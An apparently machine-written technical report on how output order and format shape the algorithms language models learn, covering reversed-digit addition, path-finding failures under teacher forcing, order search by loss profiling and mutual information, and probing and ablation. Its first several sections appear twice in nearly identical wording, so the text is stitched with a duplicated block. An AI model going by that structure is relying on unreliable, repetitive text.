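# How Output Format Shapes the Algorithm a Language Model Uses and Where It Fails

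## What an output format fixes and what it leaves to the model

A large language model writes text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its designers fix the list of possible tokens before training (OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 50,257). At each step, the model takes in the input and all the tokens written so far, and outputs a probability for every token on the list. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. This procedure is called autoregressive generation.

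An output format is the order, layout and permitted form of the tokens a model must produce. Examples include "answer first, then explain", "write the digits from right to left" and "return JSON" (a machine-readable notation made of named fields). In autoregressive generation, the format affects more than presentation because the model cannot revise a token after writing it. If the first token of an answer depends on some result, the model must have that result before it writes anything.

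### The work available for one token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates those numbers in a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

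$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

so each layer adds its results to what the earlier layers left. The next-token probabilities come from the last layer at the last position. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. One consequence, which *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) builds on, is that a model's processing of an early stretch of text cannot depend on anything that follows it.

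A language model applies the same number of layers to every token. A 12-layer model applies twelve layers to the word "the" and twelve to the first digit of a long product. A longer input gives attention more to combine in parallel, but the number of sequential steps stays constant, as *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) points out. Intermediate results that aren't written as tokens don't add steps either. In practice, software stores the layer outputs for earlier positions to save time, but those outputs are determined entirely by the tokens, and a later position can read them only from the next layer up. The longest chain of steps from the text to the next token therefore never exceeds the number of layers.

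Writing a token does get around this limit, because the token becomes input to the first layer at the next step. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written sequence as the state that links one bounded computation to the next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out as tokens) can therefore supply serial computation that a shallow transformer lacks. The models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) depart from the standard design by feeding the top-layer state at each position into the input of the next, so some unwritten work carries over.

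### Every order can express the same distribution

Nothing in probability theory favours writing left to right. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the chain rule gives

$$P(a,b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b),$$

and the same holds for any number of tokens in any order. A predictor with the correct conditional probabilities assigns the same probability to a whole text whichever end it starts from. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, accordingly defends the usual order on practical grounds, one of them being that an adjacent word is easier to predict than a distant one.

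The chain rule makes the total information in a sequence the same in either direction, but the computation needed to predict it can differ. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) calculates how much information each digit carries for an ideal predictor in the 81 products of two one-digit numbers, written like 3 × 4 = 12. Left to right, the 3 and the 4 carry about 2.2 nats each (one nat is about 1.44 bits), because each could be any of nine digits, and the 12 carries none. Right to left, the final 2 carries 1.91 nats (12 of the 81 products end in 2), the 1 carries 1.10, the 4 carries 1.39, and the 3 is then certain. Both directions total 4.4 nats, but the left-to-right predictor has to multiply, while the right-to-left predictor has to know how often each digit ends a product, then find a factor, then divide.

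With 81 cases, a model can memorize either version. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained a transformer on 100 million products of two primes below 100,000, once in each direction. An ideal predictor would have a loss of 17.64 nats per line in either direction. The forward model reached 22.2, and all of the excess loss came from the multiplication. The backward model ended at about 30 and extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Its failure to learn factoring from examples is not surprising, since factoring is hard for any known conventional method.

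The difference is much smaller for ordinary prose. In the same study, the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher than the forward model's on English and 2.65% higher on French. Order seems to matter a little when the text is loosely structured and a great deal when one direction requires a much harder computation.

### What training finds

Order matters in practice partly because some orders make the steps harder. Another reason is that a real model, with limited capacity and data, may not learn the right conditional probabilities.

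More training data can sometimes make up for a harder output order. *Order Matters* (2015) used an LSTM, an older kind of network, on artificial data in which one "head" variable determined the odds for all the others. With 20,000 training examples, the network learned the distribution whether the head came first or last. With fewer examples and some randomness in the data, putting the head first was always easier. Even unlimited data cannot overcome some limits on capacity. In *OrderGPT*, Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026) prove that for certain chains of variables, a model with a small enough output layer can represent the data exactly when it follows the chain, but falls short on average when it has to handle random orders.

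Training can also miss a solution that the model could represent. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used graphs in which *d* separate arms lead out from a centre. They trained models to write the path from the centre to a named end point. The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about one time in *d*, no better than chance.

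The cause was teacher forcing, the standard training method, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer while seeing the correct tokens before it. Once the first step of the path is visible, every later step is a lookup in which the model finds the edge that starts at the current node and copies its other end. The models learned this lookup, which left almost no training signal for the first step, the only one that requires tracing a whole arm. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path from the end point back to the centre, every step became a lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task.

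Some models with these architectures did learn to write the forward path on the easier graphs when the experimenters hid the earlier answer tokens during training, but on most graphs this harder training failed even to fit the examples. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) reports an equally large contrast on a simpler task. Each term of a sequence is the previous term plus a new input, or zero if that sum is negative. Transformers trained to write 20 terms in order succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for those trained to write them last to first.

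Addition works the same way. In 445 + 555, the right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so one writes 0 and passes a 1, called a carry, to the next column on the left. That column's digits sum to 9, so the carry makes 10 and another carry moves left. The same thing happens in the third column, and the answer is 1000. A carry that passes through one or more columns whose digits sum to 9 is called a cascading carry. If 555 is changed to 554, the answer is 999, so the last column alone determines the first digit here.

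A model that writes a sum in plain order (most significant digit first) must work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. Several groups have trained models to write sums in reversed order (least significant digit first) because each digit then depends only on its own column and the carry from the previous column.

### Three kinds of format choice

The choices that this report calls format choices differ in what they constrain.

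## What an output format fixes and what it leaves to the model

A large language model writes text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its designers fix the list of possible tokens before training (GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257). At each step the model takes in the input and the tokens written so far, and outputs a probability for every token on the list. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. This procedure is called autoregressive generation.

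An output format is the order, layout and permitted form of the tokens a model must produce. Examples include "answer first, then explain", "write the digits from right to left" and "return JSON" (a machine-readable notation made of named fields). In autoregressive generation, the format affects more than presentation because the model cannot revise a token after writing it. If the first token of an answer depends on some result, the model must have that result before it writes anything.

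### The work available for one token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates those numbers in a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

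$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

so each layer adds its results to what the earlier layers left. The next-token probabilities come from the last layer at the last position. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. One consequence, which *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) builds on, is that a model's processing of an early stretch of text cannot depend on anything that follows it.

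A language model applies the same number of layers to every token, whether the token is the word "the" or the first digit of a long product. A longer input gives attention more to combine in parallel, but the number of sequential steps stays constant, as *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) points out. Software usually stores the layer outputs for earlier positions to save time, but the tokens fully determine those outputs, and a later position can read them only from the next layer up. The longest chain of steps from the text to the next token therefore never exceeds the number of layers.

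Writing a token gets around the limit because the model feeds the token back into its first layer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written sequence as the state that links one bounded computation to the next. A chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out as tokens) can therefore supply serial computation that a shallow transformer lacks, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. But the models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) also carry over some unwritten work, because they feed the top-layer state at each position into the input of the next position.

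### Every order can express the same distribution

Nothing in probability theory favours writing left to right. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the chain rule gives

$$P(a,b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b),$$

and the same holds for any number of tokens in any order. A predictor with the correct conditional probabilities assigns the same probability to a whole text whichever end it starts from. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, accordingly defends the usual order on practical grounds, one of them being that an adjacent word is easier to predict than a distant one.

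Under the chain rule, the total information in a sequence is the same whether it is predicted left to right or right to left, but the computation required can differ. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) calculated how much information each digit carries for an ideal predictor, using the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like 3 × 4 = 12. Left to right, the 3 and the 4 carry about 2.2 nats each (one nat is about 1.44 bits), because each could be any of nine digits, and the 12 carries none. Right to left, the final 2 carries 1.91 nats (12 of the 81 products end in 2), the 1 carries 1.10, the 4 carries 1.39, and the 3 is then certain. Both directions total 4.4 nats, but predicting left to right requires multiplying, while predicting right to left requires knowing how often each digit ends a product, then finding a factor, then dividing.

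A model can memorize either version when there are only 81 cases. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained a transformer on 100 million products of two primes below 100,000, once in each direction. An ideal predictor would have a loss of 17.64 nats per line in either direction. The forward model reached 22.2, and all of its excess loss came from the multiplication. The backward model ended at about 30 and extracted less than one bit about the larger prime from the product. Factoring by any known conventional method takes far more steps than multiplying, which puts a model with a fixed number of layers at a disadvantage.

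The difference is much smaller for ordinary prose. In the same study, the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher than the forward model's on English and 2.65% higher on French. Order seems to have a small effect when the text is loosely structured and a large one when one direction requires a much harder computation than the other.

### What training finds

A real model has limited capacity and data, so it may never learn the right conditional probabilities. Whether it does can also depend on the order in which it generates the output.

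More data can sometimes make up for a harder output order. *Order Matters* (2015) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on artificial data in which one "head" variable determined the probabilities of all the others. With 20,000 training examples, the network learned the distribution whether the head came first or last. With fewer examples and some randomness in the data, learning was always easier with the head first. A lack of capacity is harder to overcome. *OrderGPT* (Yang, Lyu and Hu, 2026) proves that, for certain chains of variables, a model with a small output layer can represent the data exactly when it follows the chain, but falls short on average, even with unlimited data, when it has to handle random orders.

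Training can also miss a solution that the model can represent. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built graphs in which *d* separate arms lead out from a centre. They trained models to write the path from the centre to a named end point. The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm only about one time in *d*, the rate expected from guessing.

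Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to teacher forcing, the standard training method, in which the model predicts each token of a correct answer from the correct tokens before it. Once the first step of the path is visible, the model can look up every later step by finding the edge that starts at the current node and copying its other end. The models learned this lookup, but the first step still required tracing a whole arm, and one token per example was too weak a signal to learn that from. When the models had to write the path from the end point back to the centre, every step became a lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task.

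Some models with these architectures did learn to write the forward path on the easier graphs when the earlier answer tokens were hidden during training. On most graphs, though, models trained in this harder way failed to fit even the training examples. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) reports a similarly large difference between output orders on a simpler task. Each term of a sequence is the previous term plus a new input, or zero if that sum is negative. Transformers trained to write 20 terms in order succeeded 99.6% of the time, while those trained to write them last to first succeeded 5.6% of the time.

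Addition has a similar structure. In 445 + 555, the right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries the 1 to the next column. The middle digits sum to 9, and the carry makes 10, so another 1 moves left. The same thing happens in the left-hand column, and the answer is 1000. A carry that passes through one or more columns whose digits sum to 9 is called a cascading carry. If 555 is changed to 554, the answer is 999, so the first digit of the answer here depends on the last column.

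To write a sum in plain order (most significant digit first), a model must work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. In reversed order (least significant digit first), each digit depends only on its own column and one carry, which is why several groups have trained models to write sums this way.

### Three kinds of format choice

Format choices differ in what they constrain, and a single task can involve all of these:

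- Token order. This covers the order of digits, of answer and reasoning, and of the parts of a larger object. *Order Matters* trained small networks to write out the grammatical tree of a sentence. Writing each branch to its end before starting the next gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 89.5%. Writing the same trees level by level gave 81.5%.
- The marking of positions and numbers. A transformer needs a position encoding, which is information about where each token stands in the sequence. Designers also decide whether 1000 reaches the model as one token or four. Papadopoulos and colleagues padded every prime to five digits, so that each column always stood in the same place, and spelled the multiplication sign with three tokens to make the arithmetic easier to learn.
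- Required structure, such as JSON, XML or a function call. A structure restricts which tokens may appear where. It often fixes an order too: a JSON object whose first field is the answer is an answer-first format, whatever the person who wrote it had in mind.

### Formats in training and formats at use

A format in the training data can change what the weights compute. The forward and backward path-finding models, for example, started from the same architecture and the same graphs but ended with different abilities. A format imposed at use, through a prompt or a program that blocks forbidden tokens, leaves the weights unchanged and alters the text the model conditions on and the tokens it may choose from. The effect can still be large, because that text determines everything the model computes next, but any skill in the requested format has to come from earlier training.

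The chain rule guarantees that different output orders give the same joint probability only for true probabilities, not for a model's estimates. *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the training data always puts one label before another, so the model's estimated probability of starting with the second label is close to zero. A model trained in one direction does not explicitly model the conditionals of the other, and *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a fair comparison of orders requires separately trained sibling models. So if models trained on reversed digits add better, that is weak evidence that a deployed model will add better when a prompt asks for reversed digits.

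Blocking tokens so that the model chooses one permitted token at a time takes little compute, but conditioning exactly on the whole output being valid can be computationally hard, as *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) explains.

### What it means to say that a model uses an algorithm

A model that gets sums right may not add the way a person does on paper. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a network implements an algorithm when its parts play the roles of the algorithm's variables and changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. For addition, some internal state would have to act as the carry. Copying that state from a run on a sum with a carry into a run on a sum without one should raise the next digit by one, as it would on paper. Often a network matches an algorithm only partially. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate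 Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) described a fine-tuned GPT-2 more accurately by using different simple algorithms for different inputs.

Error patterns are the easiest evidence to collect, since they need only outputs. Suppose a model writing in plain order uses only the hundreds and tens columns to choose its first digit. It cannot distinguish 445 + 555 from 445 + 554, so it will make mistakes on sums like these far more often than on others. Such errors are strong evidence against the full carrying procedure, but they do not establish which procedure the model uses instead. An absence of errors establishes even less. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks of similar structure, trained on the same remainder arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock), learned qualitatively different algorithms.

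A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. If a probe recovers the carry, the activations contain information about it, but the model may not use that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a representation with no causal role can be probed successfully. A powerful probe may even compute the carry itself from the digits. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control with random labels. They also warn that low accuracy doesn't prove the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak.

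Interventions directly test what a model uses. The best known is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component to see what depended on it. If the model can no longer add reliably afterwards, it needed the component, but this doesn't show what the component computed. If little changes, the component may still have mattered. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer is ablated, a later one appears to take over its function. Researchers disagree about why. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats the replacements as dormant backups that the ablation activates, while Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair comes from components that were already counteracting the removed signal. Under either explanation, a small drop in performance is poor evidence that the ablated component was idle. Swapping a state between two inputs,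 as in the carry example, is a more specific test because the proposed algorithm implies exactly which digit should change.

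## Working out what each output token depends on

The first step in choosing an output order is to list, for each output token, the smallest set of inputs and earlier outputs that determines it. In the tasks below, the inputs alone determine every token, so earlier outputs matter by how much they shorten these lists. Changing the order changes which outputs come earlier, and therefore what each list contains. The aim is an order that keeps every list short, because the model has to process each list in one pass through its layers.

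### A recurrence forwards and backwards

In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera call the running-sum task from the previous section the ReLU task, after a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the outputs are $y_1 = x_1$ and then

$$y_i = \max(x_i + y_{i-1},\, 0).$$

For the inputs 4, −7, −7, −3, 8, the outputs are 4, 0, 0, 0, 8. When the outputs are written from first to last, each one after the first depends on two values, one input and the previous output, however long the sequence is.

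Backwards, the model has to start with the final 8. That depends on $x_5$ and $y_4$, but $y_4$ isn't on the page yet, so the list unwinds to all five inputs. The later steps go like this:

| Token to write | What the next term reveals about it | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $y_4 = 0$ | $y_4 + 8 = 8$ | 0 |
| $y_3 = 0$ | $y_3 - 3$ is zero or less | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| $y_2 = 0$ | $y_2 - 7$ is zero or less | 0 to 7 |
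| $y_1 = 4$ | nothing needed, since $y_1 = x_1$ | 4 |

The step back to $y_4$ is easy because the maximum left the sum 8 unchanged, so the model can recover $y_4$ by subtraction. At earlier steps, the maximum replaced negative sums with zeros, and the model can't tell from a zero which negative sum it replaced. To choose among the four candidates for $y_3$, the model has to run the recurrence forwards from $x_1$. In a plain running sum, without the maximum, only the first token of the backward order would be hard.

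Sato and colleagues estimate a total of about $L$ operations forwards and $L(L+1)/2$ backwards for a sequence of length $L$, or 20 and 210 for 20 terms. These totals include operations that can run in parallel, whereas the number of layers limits only the steps that must run one after another. A parallel shortcut exists because the last output is the largest of zero and certain sums counted back from the final input. The results suggest that models rarely learned this shortcut in training.

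They tested five more recurrences in which different earlier values can lead to the same next term (for example, 3 and −3 have the same square). For each task, they trained a six-layer model on 100,000 examples and counted an answer as correct only if all 20 terms were right.

| Task | Rule for the next term | Success forwards | Success backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(x_i + y_{i-1}, 0)$ | 99.6% | 5.6% |
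| Square | $(x_i^2 + y_{i-1}^2) \bmod N$ | 100% | 0.1% |
| Triangle | $\lvert((y_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 2N) - N\rvert$ | 100% | 0.2% |
| MLP | output of a small fixed network, rounded down, mod $N$ | 100% | 9.4% |
| Sine | a scaled sine of $y_{i-1} + x_i$, rounded down, mod $N$ | 100% | 6.2% |
| Cubic | $(y_{i-1}^3 + x_i) \bmod N$ | 100% | 1.6% |

At 50 terms, every forward model still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, and no backward model got above 0.6%. Attention was also more spread out in the backward models, as one would expect if each of their output tokens has more dependencies. On the 50-term ReLU task, average attention entropy was 4.3 in the backward model and 1.5 in the forward model.

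### Path-finding and the copied prefix

In the path-finding task of Bachmann and Nagarajan, a single token has a long list. Suppose node 7 is the centre, one arm runs 7 → 3 → 9 → 4, the other runs 7 → 5 → 2 → 8, and the model must write the path to 8. The input lists the six edges in shuffled order, then the start and the goal. The tokens of the answer depend on the following:

- 7 is a copy of the start.
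- 5 depends on the goal and every edge of its arm. Nothing near the centre distinguishes 5 from 3, so the model has to trace 8 back to 2, 2 back to 5, and 5 back to 7.
- 2 depends on the 5 just written and the edge 5 → 2.
- 8 depends on the 2 just written and the edge 2 → 8.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that the path has no junctions when written backwards, as 8, 2, 5, 7. Each token after the goal therefore depends on only one edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models that wrote the path backwards scored at least 96% on almost every type of graph. The exceptions were two models trained from scratch on graphs with 20 arms. Both scored 0%, while a pretrained GPT-2 Large scored 99.9%.

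In the forward order, teacher forcing lets the model copy every move after the first, so those moves give it no practice at tracing an arm back from its goal. To confirm the copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained models a random neighbour of the centre as the first move. The models followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the 20-arm graphs, which they had failed to fit.

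The first move is hard to learn on its own, and the copied moves don't help. When the same researchers trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first move, so that the copying habit couldn't interfere, its accuracy stayed near chance, at 50.2% with two arms and 18.9% with five.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is that training has to find a whole chain of operations at once. If tracing an arm takes $l$ operations and there are $|C|$ candidates for each, there are $|C|^l$ possible chains. A chain with one wrong operation ends at an arbitrary node, so getting most of the chain right doesn't lower the loss. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker if a model tends to repeat one operation, since every step here is the same.

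If the earlier answer tokens are hidden during training but the model must still output the whole path, it can no longer get 2 by looking up 5. It has to find 2 by going back one edge from the goal. Finding 5 starts with the same step, so training on the later moves also gives the model practice for the first one. GPT-2 Large trained this way scored between 97.8% and 99.9% on four of six graph types, and where the researchers tracked individual moves, it learned those nearest the goal first. It scored 0% on the other two types, which had 20 arms or very long arms. Of the models trained from scratch, only one solved any graph type, and it solved only the simplest.

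A smaller change can have a similar effect. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next two tokens at once, though the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. With 500,000 examples, these models reached 100% accuracy on graphs with two five-node paths, while models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50%. The researchers also tested binary trees, which branch at every node, so a model can't find the next move by copying. Ordinary training improved with more data on these trees but still did worse than two-token training in most settings, so the benefit of two-token training can't come only from blocking the shortcut. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer model, the extra target trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node before the goal.

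Arvid Frydenlund disputes how much of the failure is due to the shortcut. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) found that models could learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, and attributed part of the difficulty to how the input represents the graph. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), small models learned the task when only some of the earlier answer tokens were hidden. They also learned it when the input listed each arm's edges in order, even with edges from other arms in between. Attention can only pass information forwards, so when the list is shuffled, the model must handle two cases, depending on which of two connected edges comes first.

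Frydenlund concludes that models need easier subtasks to build on, and that the wider claim about next-token prediction and planning is unfounded or at least extremely limited. Masking, one of the fixes, worked less well as the graphs grew. In the basic forward setup, Frydenlund saw the same failure on graphs of only nine nodes, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level accuracy.

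The length of the list also matters. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model on arms of one length, asked it for only the first move, and found the longest arms on which models beat chance. A small transformer trained from scratch reached three steps of lookahead. The shortest arms in the original study had four nodes beyond the centre, just past that limit. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off.

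Learning the method seems harder than using it. Models that had learned it on shorter arms still beat chance at up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six or more steps never beat chance. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the backward path before answering, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. A format whose answer must begin with a token that depends on many steps can therefore still work if the model may write those steps before the answer.

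### Searching for an order by training loss

When the dependencies are unknown, Sato and colleagues propose choosing the output order by loss profiling, which relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn easy patterns first. They rewrite the training answers in many candidate orders and train a small transformer on the mixture for one or two passes through the data. They then measure its loss on held-out examples for each order and pick the order with the lowest loss. A single run can compare up to 10,080 orders.

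Thirteen tokens can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so the full method adds a two-stage search. The global stage cuts the sequence into a few blocks, profiles different arrangements of them (including reversed ones), keeps the best, and repeats with more blocks. The local stage then rearranges tokens within small blocks. This works only if swapping neighbouring tokens has a small effect on how easily a model learns, which the researchers assume.

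From random starting orders, the search recovered the forward order for 13 terms of the ReLU task and for 10 terms of Square and Triangle. It also rediscovered the reversed digit order for multiplication. At 20 terms, random starts failed on all six recurrences, and the best model succeeded 24.2% of the time. The search reached 40 terms on the ReLU and MLP tasks, but its starting candidates already contained much of the answer because their small blocks were in the right internal order.

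The search is also slow. For 20 terms of a recurrence, it took about eight hours, while a full training run took 17 minutes. Anyone with fewer than about 30 candidate orders could train a model on each in less time. A single profiling run over a short list of candidates is much faster than the full search and probably more practical.

In the same study, an output order that respected the dependencies still failed. The task used systems of four variables, a, b, c and d, whose values depend on the two previous time steps. In the version with arithmetic modulo 19, no variable depends on another at the same time step, so the order within a step shouldn't matter. But models succeeded 100% of the time when they wrote a, b, c, d at each step and 0% when they wrote a, d, b, c. Sato and colleagues don't explain the difference. They stopped training after ten passes through the data, so the failing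 order may just be slower to learn.

In the ReLU version of these systems, four token orders that respected the dependencies gave success rates from 63% to 100%. The best order mixed tokens from different time steps, and its advantage grew as outputs got longer. With 60 output tokens, it still succeeded 94.5% of the time, while the success rate for the natural order, one time step after another, had fallen to 0.3%.

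Loss profiling found a good order for five of the six systems it was tried on. On the sixth, it ranked an order with an early loss of 2.46 above one with an early loss of 2.48. After full training, the model succeeded 1.4% of the time with the first order and 64.5% with the second. When early losses are this close, it makes sense to train on several of the leading orders.

### Ordering by mutual information

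Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, choose an order for fixed-length outputs by counting, without training a model first. They score each output position by its mutual information with the input, meaning how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the token there. For an input $S$ and an output token $t$, this is

$$I(S;t) = \sum_{s,v} P(s,v)\,\log\frac{P(s,v)}{P(s)\,P(v)},$$

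where $s$ runs over the possible inputs and $v$ over the possible values of the token. The position with the highest score comes first. The method then treats that token as part of the input, scores the remaining positions again, and repeats.

On six arithmetic tasks, small models trained from scratch averaged 94.96% accuracy with the mutual-information order, against 74.84% left to right and 86.29% with the digits reversed. The best order for each task, found by trying every order, averaged 97.33%. The largest gain came on a puzzle that gives the number of heads and legs in a group of chickens and rabbits and asks how many there are of each. Accuracy on it was 34.92% left to right, 45.04% reversed and 89.48% with the mutual-information order.

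The best order for that puzzle (92.12%) wrote the units digits of both answers before either tens digit. Full reversal also wrote each units digit before its tens digit but did far worse, so here too, orders that seem equally valid gave very different results.

Yang and colleagues compared the output orders at the point in training where the best order's accuracy levelled off, so some of the gaps reflect slower learning and might shrink with more training. The gaps were smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was 96.0% with output tokens ordered by mutual information, 95.0% in reverse order and 92.2% left to right.

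It is less clear why the method works, because its score doesn't measure how hard a digit is to compute. The score is mutual information, which equals the uncertainty about a token minus the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. In arithmetic the input fully determines the answer, so no uncertainty remains, and the score is just the entropy of each digit, or how evenly its values are spread. Adding earlier digits to the input doesn't change the score. The method therefore puts the digits with the highest entropy first.

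Addition shows the weakness of ordering tokens by entropy. If the data include every pair of numbers from 000 to 999, each of the last three digits of the sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. These digits therefore get the same entropy score, although carries make some orders much easier than others. This may be why the method reached 97.46% on addition, while simple reversal reached 99.99%. Entropy is probably best used as a low-compute way to generate candidate orders to test alongside those from a dependency list.

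Neither method helps much with ordinary prose. Sato and colleagues exclude natural language from their study because common word pairs such as "live" and "in" let a model predict well in almost any order, and words like "the" give hints about the original order. Language models also stay moderately accurate in a poor order, whereas accuracy on the recurrences collapses.

Yang and colleagues did try text, but they copied one informative word to the front of each sentence and left the rest in its usual order. This lowered GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 18.98 to 14.59. However, the score excludes the prediction of the copied word, which the model can see while it predicts the rest of the sentence, so the hint alone should bring some improvement. Their text classification test is easier to interpret because it reordered only four yes-or-no labels. Average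 accuracy on the English datasets was 83.40% with the labels ordered by mutual information, 82.25% in the usual order and 81.36% in reverse order.

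## Choosing the digit order for arithmetic

A model that writes the answer to 128 + 367 = 495 in plain order has to start with the 4. The hundreds digits give 1 + 3 = 4, but this digit also depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. It doesn't, because 2 + 6 = 8, and a carry from the units would only raise that to 9. The units do produce a carry, since 8 + 7 = 15, so the second digit is 9. The final 5 depends only on the 8 and the 7.

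In reversed order, the model writes the sum of 128 and 367 as 594. The 5 depends on 8 and 7, the 9 on 2, 6 and the carry of 1 from the units, and the 4 on 1, 3 and the carry of 0 from the tens.

This sum is fairly easy in either order because it has no cascading carry. When a carry does cascade, as in 445 + 555, the first digit in plain order depends on the last column. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a method that always adds two *n*-digit numbers correctly in plain order needs all 2*n* digits before it writes anything. The proof adds a number made only of 9s to a number that is zero except perhaps in one place. For example, 999 + 000 has no thousands digit but 999 + 010 = 1009 does, so ignoring any one digit can make the first digit of the answer wrong.

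A model writing in reversed order doesn't write down the carry, so it has to recover it from the previous column. The two operand digits in that column usually determine the carry. If they sum to 9, the answer digit already written there shows whether there is one, since a 9 means that no carry came in and a 0 means that one came in and passed on. The model therefore never has to look back more than one column, however long the chain of carries.

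### The original result

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a small open-source GPT model with six layers and 10.6 million parameters, from scratch on sums of two numbers with up to three digits. Each character was one token. In plain order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85% with 10,000 training examples. In reversed order, the model went from failing to adding almost perfectly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples, and it had learned the task by about 2,500.

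Sampling sums uniformly at random produces few short numbers and an uneven mix of carries, so the researchers built the training set from all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with equal numbers of examples for zero, one, two and three carries. In a test with zero-padded numbers (029 for 29), balancing the carries raised overall accuracy only from 97.74% to 98.29%, but accuracy on sums with three carries rose from 94.98% to 98.22%.

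An appendix to the same study documents a flaw in the headline comparison. Only the reversed examples began and ended with a dollar sign. Adding them to the plain format raised its accuracy from 88.17% to 97.76%, close to the 99.97% that reversed order reached with 10,000 examples. About four-fifths of the gap therefore came from marking where each problem starts and ends. Reversed order was still more accurate and needed fewer examples when both formats had dollar signs.

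The advantage of reversed order also grew with the length of the numbers. For sums of up to 10 digits, plain order needed more examples as the numbers got longer, while reversed order needed roughly the same number. A model that could already add *k*-digit numbers in reversed order needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to learn one more digit.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models used the short lists that the theory predicts. They replaced the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and asked for the third. The reversed-order model was never off by more than 1 and was exactly right 81.26% of the time, as expected if it added the current column correctly but sometimes got the carry wrong. The plain-order model was right 49.88% of the time.

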